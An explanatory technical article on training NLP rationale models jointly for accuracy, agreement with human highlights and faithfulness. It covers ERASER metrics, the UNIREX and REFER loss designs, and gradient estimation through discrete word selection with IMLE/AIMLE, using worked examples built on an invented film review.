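# Training rationale models jointly for accuracy, agreement with human highlights, and faithfulness

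## The three goals and how each is scored

In natural language processing, a rationale is the subset of words in a text that explains the label a model predicted for it. Researchers who build rationale models want the labels to be correct, the rationales to convince people, and the rationales to reflect what the model used. These goals can conflict, because a model that learns to mark the words people would mark may mark words its own predictions do not depend on. Measuring how often this happens, and how much harm it does, requires a separate score for each goal.

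Here is a 25-word film review whose correct label is "positive":

> The plot drags in the middle, but the acting is superb and the final scene, set at the old harbour, is warm, funny and moving.

A *task model* reads the review and outputs a probability for each label, say 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. An *extractor* scores each word's importance to that prediction. If the five top-scoring words are, in order, "superb", "but", "warm", "moving" and "acting", they form the rationale. In *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), a framework for training the task model and extractor together, the extractor can be either a network with its own parameters or an attribution method. An attribution method is a fixed procedure, such as integrated gradients, that computes word scores from a trained task model and has no trainable parameters of its own.

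Task models differ in how much of the review they receive. A full-input model gets all 25 words, and the extractor's scores are an estimate of which ones mattered to it. In a select-then-predict model, the extractor (here called the selector) first selects five words, and the task model (here called the predictor) receives only those. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016 and trained the two parts jointly. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) kept the design but trained the parts separately. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts, use its attention weights or gradients to score the words, cut each text down to the top-scoring words, and train a new classifier on the cut texts alone. They call this faithful by construction because the second classifier cannot use words it never receives.

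Word scores from a full-input model don't have this guarantee. In a Transformer, the kind of network nearly all of these models use, the internal representation at the position of "superb" can include information from any other word in the review. Jain and colleagues point out that a high score there may therefore reflect an interaction between words, which a heatmap over single words doesn't show. Select-then-predict models provide the guarantee by withholding the rest of the text from the predictor, and Chan and colleagues note that such models typically predict labels less well. Their framework keeps the full input and trains for faithfulness through an extra term in the loss.

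### Three goals that can come apart

Task performance is the easiest goal to score, using either accuracy on held-out texts or macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the labels. It is one of the three goals because any extra training goal that changes the task model's parameters can also change its predictions. An attribution method applied after training does not affect task performance.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions for the other two goals. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers sometimes measure plausibility by asking people to rate rationales, but more often they compare the rationales with human highlights, the words or sentences that annotators marked as supporting the correct label.

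A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose nearly every training review containing the word "harbour" happened to be positive, and the task model learned to predict "positive" from that word. An extractor trained separately to imitate human highlights will still mark "superb", "warm", "funny" and "moving". Anyone reading the review would accept that explanation, yet deleting all four words would barely change the prediction. An extractor that marks "harbour" instead identifies the word the model used, but its explanation would persuade nobody. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text*, draw a similar contrast with two heatmaps for a positive film review, one highlighting the words a person would expect and the other highlighting irrelevant words. Both heatmaps may be faithful, because each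 explains a different model.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. That leaves experiments on the model itself, commonly deleting words from the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

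### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human highlights, turned two such deletion tests into standard scores. Let *p* be the probability that the task model gives to the label it predicted on the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)

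For the film review, *p*(full text) is 0.90. If deleting the five rationale words lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the prediction flips to "negative" because 0.35 is below one half. If the five words alone give 0.80, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on those words. Despite the name, sufficiency is better when it is low, since the five words alone then nearly reproduce the prediction.

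Both formulas use the predicted label, whether or not it is correct. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice that wrong predictions should be as open to explanation as right ones.

The two scores detect different faults, so a rationale can do well on one and badly on the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applies the deletion tests to human highlights instead of machine-made rationales. One of its texts is a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, of which the annotator highlighted one. The highlighted attack alone was enough for the model's full confidence, but deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack remained. The highlight was therefore sufficient but had almost no comprehensiveness. In another case, the model had to compare a sentence beginning "A man sits on a couch" with "The man is laying down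 on the couch". The annotators highlighted "sits" and "laying". Deleting the two words removed 0.999 of the probability, but keeping only those two removed 0.998 of it. The prediction needed both words, but they were not enough on their own. Carton and colleagues think this happened because the model had not learned that the two words conflict.

Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident, which is a bad sign for the rationale. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, zero when the rest of the text adds nothing to its confidence, and positive when it adds something. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) illustrates negative sufficiency with a film-review snippet in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone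 make "positive" more probable than the whole sentence does. Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which is one reason to doubt that these scores measure only faithfulness.

Published sufficiency scores need checking before they are compared, because some researchers reverse the scale so that higher is better. Carton and colleagues set any negative drop to zero and subtract the result from 1, so the film review's 0.10 becomes 0.90. Resck and colleagues multiply by −1, which gives −0.10. Chan and colleagues and Kamp and colleagues keep the original direction, where lower is better. Setting negative drops to zero also loses information, because a rationale that raises the model's confidence and one that leaves it unchanged both score 1.

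### Averaging over rationale lengths

The choice of five words was arbitrary. Most extractors score every word, so someone has to decide how many words to include in the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues considered using the average length of human highlights in each dataset. For extractors with continuous scores, they instead use five lengths, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). They run the task model on the shortened text at each length and report the average.

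The table below shows the calculation for the film review, using invented probabilities and rounding up to whole words. The 20 percent row is the five-word rationale from before.

| Share of words | Words in rationale | *p* without them | Comprehensiveness | *p* on them alone | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
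| 10% | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | | 0.19 |

The average rewards an extractor for ranking the most influential words first, since those words count at every length. It also treats short and long texts differently. One percent of a 774-token review is about eight tokens, but one percent of a 25-word text is a quarter of a word, so the first rows for short texts depend on how the code rounds.

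The formula DeYoung and colleagues print starts the sum at bin zero and divides by the number of bins plus one, so five lengths give six terms. If bin zero is an empty rationale, its comprehensiveness is zero, and the average in the table drops from 0.38 to 0.32. Chan and colleagues describe a plain average over the five lengths. A gap of this size between two papers could come from the divisor alone, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

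### Token F1 and AUPRC

Agreement with human highlights needs no task model, only the two sets of words. Suppose that annotators highlighted four words of the review: "superb", "warm", "funny" and "moving". The extractor selected five, and three of them ("superb", "warm" and "moving") are among the four. Precision is the share of selected words that people also highlighted, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of highlighted words that the extractor found, 3/4 = 0.75. Token F1 combines them:

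token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

Token F1 scores one fixed selection of tokens. IOU F1, a more lenient variant, compares whole spans. It divides the overlap of two spans by their union and counts a match if the result is above 0.5, so one stray word at the edge of a long phrase usually doesn't prevent a match.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, scores the extractor's ranking of all the words, so it needs no cut-off. The usual stepwise estimate of the area is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the highlighted words. The extractor's list begins "superb", "but", "warm", "moving", "acting", and suppose "funny" is sixth. The four highlighted words are then at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 6, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which gives a mean of 0.77. An extractor that ranked all four highlighted words at the top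 would score 1.

A random ordering of this review would average an AUPRC of about 0.26, and the figure rises as texts get shorter or highlights get denser. DeYoung and colleagues measured 0.186 for random scores on their MultiRC dataset and 0.594 on CoS-E. An AUPRC of 0.60 is therefore excellent on MultiRC but barely better than random on CoS-E.

### ERASER and its datasets

DeYoung and colleagues at Northeastern University and Salesforce Research built ERASER because earlier researchers had each used their own datasets and metrics, so nobody could compare their methods. They converted seven existing datasets to one format with labels and human highlights, and published baseline models and the scores above. Four of the datasets matter most for joint training. The other three are Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER.

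| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Human highlights | Share of training text highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 774 | Spans of words | 9% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true or false? | 303 | Whole sentences | 17% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right? | 28 | Short snippets of words | 27% |
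| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 16 per sentence | Single words | 27% |

Agreement scores depend on how annotators highlighted the text. A highlighted stretch in MultiRC is about 21 tokens long, including articles and prepositions, so an extractor that marks only the two or three decisive words will have high precision but low recall. In Movies, the original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, so an extractor can lose precision for selecting a valid phrase that they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive highlights on the Movies test reviews to reduce this problem.

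e-SNLI has a rule that bears directly on sufficiency. ERASER stores the two sentences of each pair, the premise and the hypothesis, as separate documents, which is why the average length looks so small. For pairs labelled neutral (the premise leaves the hypothesis open), annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A rationale that matches those highlights perfectly contains nothing from the premise, yet the task is to compare the two sentences. One should expect it to be a poor basis for the prediction on its own, however well the extractor works.

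People do not agree perfectly on highlights. On Movies and e-SNLI, individual annotators reached an F1 of about 0.80 against the majority of annotators. For MultiRC, members of the ERASER team re-annotated a sample and compared it with the existing highlights, which gave an F1 of 0.75. The figure for CoS-E was 0.65, so a model that scores 0.65 there agrees with the highlights about as well as a second person does.

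In the ERASER baselines, agreement and faithfulness conflict on some datasets but not others, even without training for agreement. DeYoung and colleagues trained one full-input model per dataset and scored its words in several ways, including by attention weights and by LIME, an attribution method that deletes random words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. On Movies, attention agreed better with people (AUPRC 0.417 against 0.280), while LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), and sufficiency was nearly equal. On CoS-E, LIME had a lower AUPRC than random scores but three times their comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI, LIME beat attention on all three measures. LIME's use of deletion probably helps it on deletion tests, and none of these scoring methods learned from human highlights, so the comparison cannot show what a model would lose by training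 on them. For select-then-predict models, the team published only agreement scores and task performance because it regarded those models as faithful by construction.

Besides these four ERASER datasets, researchers often report results on one from outside ERASER, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review snippets about 19 words long. The original annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in each snippet, from single words to the whole snippet, but were not asked to explain a label. Carton and colleagues later created highlights by running an algorithm over these ratings that marks a phrase when its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. The algorithm marks about 35 percent of the words. Chan and colleagues use this version alongside the four ERASER datasets. Agreement with SST highlights is therefore agreement with a rule for finding strongly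 worded phrases, which is probably an easier target for a sentiment model than a person's account of why a review is positive.

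## Writing the joint loss and deciding what each term trains

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps so as to reduce a single number, the loss. A rationale model with three goals needs a loss that falls when the labels improve, when the extractor's scores move closer to the human highlights, and when the predictions depend more on the rationale. In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues add up four terms:

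total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

Whoever trains the model fixes the weights α_c, α_s and α_p beforehand. The task loss has a weight of 1.

The task loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the task model gives to the correct label. The correct label for the film review about the old harbour is "positive", and the model gives it a probability of 0.90, so the task loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

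### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency as losses

The two faithfulness losses make the same comparisons as the deletion scores, but with cross-entropies in place of probabilities. Let CE(·) be the cross-entropy on whichever version of the text the task model receives. Then

comprehensiveness difference = CE(full text) − CE(text without the rationale)

sufficiency difference = CE(rationale alone) − CE(full text)

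Lower is better for both. Comprehensiveness therefore changes direction: a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score but a strongly negative comprehensiveness difference.

That creates a problem, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and so the comprehensiveness difference has no lower one. Suppose the task model already gives "positive" a probability of only 0.01 when the rationale is missing, and training pushes this down to 0.0001. The comprehensiveness score rises by less than 0.01, but the difference falls by 4.6, over forty times the review's whole task loss. Training could go on lowering the total loss in this way while the labels got worse. Chan and colleagues prevent it with a margin, m_c:

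comprehensiveness loss = max(−m_c, comprehensiveness difference) + m_c

Once the difference falls below −m_c, the loss is zero, so this term no longer changes the model for that text. With a margin of 1, the loss reaches zero when deleting the rationale divides the probability by e, about 2.72. For the review, that is a fall from 0.90 to 0.33.

The sufficiency loss has the same form with its own margin, m_s. This margin matters less because the cross-entropy on the rationale alone cannot go below zero. The sufficiency difference therefore cannot go below −CE(full text), which is −0.105 for the review. It can go lower only if the prediction on the full text gets worse, which the sufficiency loss slightly rewards.

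The task loss contributes 1 to the coefficient of CE(full text), the comprehensiveness loss adds α_c, and the sufficiency loss subtracts α_s. The total is 1 + α_c − α_s while both faithfulness losses are active, but only 1 − α_s if the comprehensiveness loss has reached its margin. Chan and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each faithfulness loss. At α_s = 1.0, a text whose comprehensiveness loss has reached its margin trains the model to predict the label only from the rationale, not from the full input. They found that 0.5 usually worked best for both weights, which leaves a coefficient of 0.5 in that case.

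Chan and colleagues also describe two other sufficiency losses. One takes the absolute value of the difference, so it also penalizes a rationale that predicts the label better than the full text does. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the probabilities of all the labels, not just the correct one. The choice of loss made little difference on SST, though the margin version had slightly better sufficiency.

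Both faithfulness losses depend on how long the rationale is, so Chan and colleagues average each one over several lengths, as ERASER does for its scores. Each length needs two extra runs of the task model, one on the text without the rationale and one on the rationale alone. Five lengths would take eleven runs per text, including the single run an ordinary classifier needs.

### Why training uses the correct label

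The losses use the correct label instead of the predicted label used in the scores. Chan and colleagues say they chose the correct label for stability, because the predicted label can change from one training step to the next.

Suppose that early in training the task model gives "positive" a probability of only 0.45 and so predicts "negative" for the review. A comprehensiveness loss for the predicted label would train the model to become less sure of "negative" when "superb" and "warm" are missing, and so to treat these words as evidence of a bad review. A few steps later the prediction might flip, and the same loss would then train the model to do the opposite. A loss for the correct label would always train the model to treat these words as evidence of a good review.

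The correct label also matches the highlights, because annotators marked words that support it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that highlights are noisy supervision when the model predicts a different label. They argue that the problem is small in joint training, because the task loss moves predictions toward the correct labels.

This argument is weakest for texts that the finished model still gets wrong, because the extractor has learned to mark words for one label and the scores measure them against another. For *REFER*, a later framework with the same four losses, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) report a sufficiency of 0.049 on texts the model labels correctly and 0.157 on texts it gets wrong. The latter are probably harder in other ways too, so the choice of label may not explain the whole gap.

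### The plausibility loss and its missing half

For the plausibility loss, the extractor gives each word a probability that people highlighted it. Chan and colleagues print this formula:

plausibility loss = −Σ *r* × ln(*q*)

The sum runs over the words of the text, *q* is the extractor's probability for a word, and *r* is 1 if people highlighted the word and 0 if they did not. Unhighlighted words therefore add nothing to the sum. As printed, the formula reaches its minimum of zero when the extractor gives all 25 words a probability of 1, but then the extractor can't rank the words to select a rationale. Chan and colleagues print the same formula in the workshop version of their paper, and Ghasemi Madani and Minervini repeat it.

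Both teams call the loss binary cross-entropy, and the standard form of binary cross-entropy has a second part for the unhighlighted words:

plausibility loss = −Σ [*r* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *q*)]

The printed version is most likely shorthand. Both papers describe the extractor as deciding whether each word is important, and learning to do this requires examples of both important and unimportant words. Anyone writing their own code should use the full form.

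The appendix to UNIREX gives an alternative without this gap, a linear loss on the extractor's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. It adds the scores of unhighlighted words and subtracts the scores of highlighted ones. Like the comprehensiveness difference, this loss could decrease without limit, so UNIREX gives it a margin as well.

The formula also sums the plausibility loss over the words, whereas many implementations average it. A sum makes this loss far larger for a 774-token film review than for a 19-word snippet, so the same α_p gives it a different effective weight on each dataset.

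### One review through the whole loss

The film review's probabilities are 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.80 on the rationale alone. The corresponding cross-entropies are 0.1054, 1.0498 and 0.2231, so the comprehensiveness difference is −0.944 and the sufficiency difference is 0.118.

For the plausibility loss, suppose the extractor's probabilities are 0.95 for "superb", 0.85 for "but", 0.80 for "warm", 0.75 for "moving", 0.70 for "acting", 0.60 for "funny" and 0.05 for each of the other 19 words. People highlighted "superb", "warm", "moving" and "funny". These four words contribute 1.07 to the sum, and the 21 unhighlighted words contribute 4.08, most of it from "but" and "acting". The total is 5.15, or 0.206 per word.

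The table uses that average, a weight of 0.5 for each added term, and illustrative margins of m_c = 1 and m_s = 0.1.

| Term | Calculation | Loss | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | −ln 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Comprehensiveness | max(−1, −0.944) + 1 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Sufficiency | max(−0.1, 0.118) + 0.1 | 0.218 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| Plausibility | 5.15 / 25 | 0.206 | 0.5 | 0.103 |
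| Total | | | | 0.345 |

Small choices change this balance a lot. With m_c = 0.5, the comprehensiveness loss would be zero, because the difference of −0.944 is already past that margin. Summing the plausibility loss over words instead of averaging it would raise its contribution to 2.57, about 90% of the new total of 2.82. The same weight of 0.5 could then produce a very different model, at least if the plausibility loss trains the same parameters as the other losses, which depends on the architecture.

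### Which loss changes which network

Training needs a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses depend on the extractor only through the list of selected words, and a slight change in a score usually doesn't change that list. If the score for "funny" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the same five words are still selected and both losses stay the same. When "funny" passes "acting" at 0.70, the list changes and the losses jump. The gradient with respect to the extractor's scores is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

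Chan and colleagues build UNIREX in two versions. In one, Dual LM, the task model and the extractor are separate Transformers of the same type, each with its own output layer. The task, comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses train the task model, and only the plausibility loss trains the extractor.

In this version, the extractor learns only from human highlights, and the task model's behaviour doesn't affect the extractor's parameters. The faithfulness losses train the task model to make its predictions depend on the words the extractor picks.

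If the task model relies on "harbour" while the extractor selects "superb", "warm" and "moving", the comprehensiveness loss is high, but no gradient can move the extractor towards "harbour". Training can reduce the loss only by fitting the task model to the highlights, so that it relies more on the selected words and less on "harbour", and becomes less confident when the selected words are removed.

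Results on SST support this. Chan and colleagues trained the two-network version with and without the faithfulness losses, keeping the extractor's plausibility loss the same. Comprehensiveness was 0.319 with the faithfulness losses and 0.142 without them, so nearly all of the gain must have come from changes in the task model. In another run, they replaced the extractor with the reverse of the human highlights, which trained the task model to depend on words that nobody had marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.242, about the same as with the highlights themselves (0.232), though sufficiency was clearly worse (0.357 against 0.249). A task model can evidently learn to depend on quite unsuitable words, at least as measured by comprehensiveness.

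Whether this is a defect depends on what the rationale is for. This training suits someone who wants a classifier that decides from the evidence people would cite, and the faithfulness scores describe the finished model. But it can't show what an existing classifier uses, because it produces a different classifier. Good agreement and faithfulness scores in this design therefore mean that a task model can rely on highlighted words, not that models trained only on labels already do.

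The design also limits what the loss weights can do. No parameter in the two networks is trained by both the plausibility loss and a faithfulness loss, so changing α_p cannot trade one off against the other. It only scales the extractor's steps, and Adam, a common training algorithm, would mostly cancel that scaling because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Raising α_p from 0.5 to 1.0 should therefore change little, apart from side effects such as which training epoch scores best.

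### Sharing an encoder

The other version of UNIREX, Shared LM, has a single Transformer encoder with two small output layers: a task head that predicts the label and an extractor head that scores each word. All four losses train the encoder, but only the task and faithfulness losses train the task head, and still only the plausibility loss trains the extractor head.

Chan and colleagues call sharing an encoder between the task model and the extractor a simple way to approximate end-to-end training, in which every loss would train every part it depends on. They expect sharing to improve faithfulness because the extractor uses the task model's representations and so has more information about how that model makes predictions. Separate networks give the extractor more capacity of its own to imitate people's choices. As expected, the shared encoder has better sufficiency on SST, while the separate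 networks have slightly better agreement with human highlights.

But "approximate" is an overstatement. The shared encoder does not supply the missing gradient, which would raise a word's score because selecting it makes the rationale more faithful. The faithfulness losses still treat the selected words as given and adjust the encoder so that the prediction depends on them. This also changes the word scores, which come from the same encoder, but nothing steers the change towards the words the task model uses.

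A shared encoder receives gradients from all four losses, so the α values matter. When the plausibility and faithfulness losses push a parameter in opposite directions, the α values determine which one prevails. With a shared encoder, summing the plausibility loss over words would make it dominate the other three.

### Sending a gradient through the selection

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini keep two separate networks and estimate the missing gradient. In REFER, the plausibility, comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses all train the extractor.

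| Design | Losses that train the task model | Losses that train the extractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two networks (UNIREX) | task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | plausibility |
| Shared encoder (UNIREX) | the same three in the task head, all four in the encoder | plausibility in the extractor head, all four in the encoder |
| Two networks with an estimated gradient (REFER) | task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | plausibility, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |

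Their paper is not quite consistent about the task loss. The introduction describes a task model that predicts from the selected words, as in a select-then-predict design, which would require the task loss to train the extractor too. But the task loss equation uses the full text, and the diagram of the training pipeline doesn't show the task loss training the extractor. The table follows the equation and the diagram.

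Researchers had tried several ways of getting a gradient past a discrete choice before this. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola used reinforcement learning, which samples selections at random and raises the probability of those that did well. It needs many samples because the result of any one selection is noisy. The straight-through estimator makes a hard selection when computing the loss, but computes the gradient as though the scores had passed through unchanged. Other methods replace the hard selection with a soft one. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) does this for choosing the top *k* items, giving every word a weight between 0 and 1 so that ordinary gradients exist. The drawback for rationales is that the task model then trains on texts with words partly present, whereas the deletion tests remove words completely.

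REFER uses AIMLE, a method from Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*. It extends IMLE, which the same three researchers had published in 2021. Both keep the selection hard. For a rationale of five words, IMLE works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every word's score and select the five highest. Write the selection as a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word.
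2. Run the task model on the selection and compute the loss. If the mask enters the network as numbers that multiply the word vectors, ordinary backpropagation gives a gradient for each entry of the mask, including the zeros. A negative value means that including more of that word would lower the loss.
3. Multiply these gradients by a step size, λ, and subtract the result from the scores. Words that would lower the loss move up, and words that raise it move down.
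4. Add the same noise as before and select the five highest words again.
5. Subtract the new mask from the old one and divide by λ. Use the result as the gradient for the extractor's scores.

In the film review, "acting" is the lowest-scoring word in the five-word rationale, and "funny" ranks just below it. Their probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 correspond to raw scores of 0.85 and 0.41. Suppose there is no noise and the mask gradient is +0.1 for "acting", −0.3 for "funny" and zero for the other words. With λ = 2, the score for "acting" falls to 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 and the score for "funny" rises to 0.41 + 0.6 = 1.01, so "funny" replaces "acting" in the rationale. The old mask minus the new one is +1 for "acting" and −1 for "funny". Dividing by λ gives score gradients of +0.5 and −0.5. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the extractor learns to score "acting" lower and "funny" higher.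 The second selection takes little compute because it doesn't require running the task model again.

The noise makes the selection random. For a single word, adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the maximum is equivalent to drawing a word with its softmax probability. For several words, the match is generally only approximate. In both cases, words near the cut-off are sometimes selected, and training averages over selections close to the current one.

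### Choosing the step size

λ must be neither too small nor too large. With λ = 1 in the example, "acting" would fall to 0.75 and "funny" would rise to 0.71, so the order would not change, the two masks would be identical, and the gradient would be zero. If λ is very large, the extractor's own scores hardly count, and the second selection consists of whichever words have the lowest mask gradients. Those gradients describe small changes to the current mask, so they are a poor guide to the effect of replacing most of the rationale.

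This dilemma arises because IMLE uses hard masks. Each word's probability of being selected, unlike a hard mask, changes smoothly with the scores. Justin Domke showed in 2010 that the calculation in step 5, done with these probabilities, gives the exact gradient as λ approaches zero. IMLE uses hard masks because the probabilities usually take too much computation. With hard masks, a λ near zero gives no gradient, and a larger λ gives a biased one.

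In IMLE the user chooses λ, while AIMLE adjusts it during training. AIMLE scales λ to the sizes of the scores and the gradient so that step 3 moves the scores by a given fraction of their overall size. It also keeps a running average of the number of nonzero entries in the difference between the masks. The fraction goes up by 0.001 when this average is at or below a target of 1, and down by 0.001 otherwise. One word can only enter a five-word rationale if another leaves, so each swap produces two nonzero entries. An average of 1 therefore means that at most about half of the training texts produce a swap at any moment, and the rest give the extractor no faithfulness gradient.

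The paper's algorithm also uses a two-sided version of the calculation. It moves the scores once with the mask gradient and once against it, selects five words each time, and divides the difference between the two masks by 2λ. For smooth functions, this approximates a derivative more accurately than the one-sided version.

Minervini and colleagues first compared the methods on a small artificial problem with up to 50 options, where they could compute the true gradient. AIMLE's estimates were closer in direction to the true gradient than those of IMLE, the straight-through estimator or the score-function estimator (the reinforcement-learning approach), and AIMLE needed far fewer samples.

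Their experiment on beer reviews is closer to rationale extraction. A network selected 5, 10 or 15 words of a review, and the model had to predict the reviewer's rating of one aspect, such as aroma, from those words alone. Training used no human highlights, but they later compared the selected words with human annotations of 993 reviews. For aroma with five words, 62 percent of the words selected with two-sided AIMLE fell within the annotations, compared with 54 percent for the better version of IMLE and 45 percent for the straight-through estimator. AIMLE and IMLE had about the same prediction error. One-sided AIMLE reached only 45 percent, so adapting λ was not enough by itself here. Because this select-then-predict design had no plausibility loss, the results cannot show how much AIMLE adds to a joint objective.

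Minervini and colleagues name one limitation, a warm-up period. The fraction starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per step, so it takes at least a hundred steps to reach 0.1. In REFER, the plausibility loss trains the extractor at full strength during that time, so the extractor probably learns to imitate human highlights first and only later receives much of a gradient from the task model.

In the REFER paper, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini print the estimator with λ times the gradient added to the scores before the second selection, whereas Minervini and colleagues subtract it. Code that followed the printed formula would raise the scores of words that increase the loss. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, since Minervini co-wrote both papers. The formula also omits the division by λ, which affects only the size of the steps. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual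 Question Answering* (2024), a later paper that uses IMLE and AIMLE to select parts of a graph when answering questions about images, has the minus sign and the division.

### What the estimated gradient changes

When the gradient passes through the selection, the extractor learns from both what the task model relies on and what people highlighted, and these can conflict. For the task model that relied on "harbour", the sufficiency loss would raise that word's score, because adding it to the rationale restores the prediction, while the plausibility loss would lower the score because nobody highlighted the word. The loss weights now influence whether the score rises or falls, which they could not do in the two-network version of UNIREX. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report higher combined scores than UNIREX on both e-SNLI and CoS-E.

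The task model still changes as well. While the extractor is learning about "harbour", the comprehensiveness loss is training the task model to rely on whatever the extractor currently selects. Either network can therefore change to match the other, and the total loss does not show which one did.

To separate the two, one could train the task model on labels alone, freeze it, and let the plausibility and faithfulness losses train only the extractor through AIMLE. The task model could not adapt to the highlights, so wherever people and the model relied on different words, closer agreement would have to lower comprehensiveness or worsen sufficiency. This setup would measure how far human highlights differ from what an ordinary classifier uses, not how much agreement reduces faithfulness in a model trained on all four losses.

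## Deciding which human highlights to train on, and how many

An extractor that reproduced human highlights exactly would get the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores as the highlights. So it is worth running the deletion tests on a dataset's highlights before training on them, using a classifier trained only on labels. If the scores are poor, the plausibility loss and the faithfulness losses will conflict unless joint training changes what the task model relies on.

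### Deletion tests on the highlights

In 2020 Carton and colleagues ran these tests on six datasets: SST, Movies, MultiRC, e-SNLI, FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia passages) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained four kinds of model on the full texts, ranging from logistic regression to the Transformer RoBERTa, which was the most accurate.

With RoBERTa, deleting the highlights lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. Keeping only the highlights lowered it by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC, counting any rise as zero. On five of the six datasets, the highlights had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for the simpler models. Part of the reason may be that a probability has less room to fall when it starts low. On SST, the logistic regression often gave its predicted label a probability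 of only 0.5 to 0.7.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by also running the model on an empty input. Suppose the task model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 with no words of the film review. The full text raises that to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. The five-word rationale alone raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.30, so its normalized sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 (here higher is better). Deleting the five words from the full text lowers the probability by 0.55, which is more than the full text's gain of 0.40, so the formula caps normalized comprehensiveness at 1.

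Normalization matters most when a model has a default answer. In the personal-attack data, a harmless comment has no highlights, and the model predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so one such comment had a sufficiency of 0.971 on the reversed scale. After normalization, highlights for harmless comments are barely more informative than an empty input.

A fall in probability doesn't always mean worse predictions. MultiRC and SST highlights had almost the same sufficiency, yet keeping only the highlights raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) reports that the accuracy of BERT, an older Transformer, rose from 68.1 percent on full texts to 73.9 percent on highlights alone for MultiRC, but fell from 90.2 to 89.4 for FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 for e-SNLI.

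These figures probably understate the value of the highlights, because BERT had been trained only on complete texts. When the researchers trained it on both full texts and highlights, its accuracy on e-SNLI highlights rose to a suspiciously high level, nearly 100 percent. Highlights for neutral pairs never include the premise, so a model can learn to guess "neutral" from its absence without comparing the sentences. The researchers call this label leakage and suggest that the highlights' value lies somewhere between the two results. By that standard, MultiRC highlights are very useful, FEVER highlights are slightly useful, and the value of e-SNLI highlights is unclear.

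### Training a model to rely on fixed word scores

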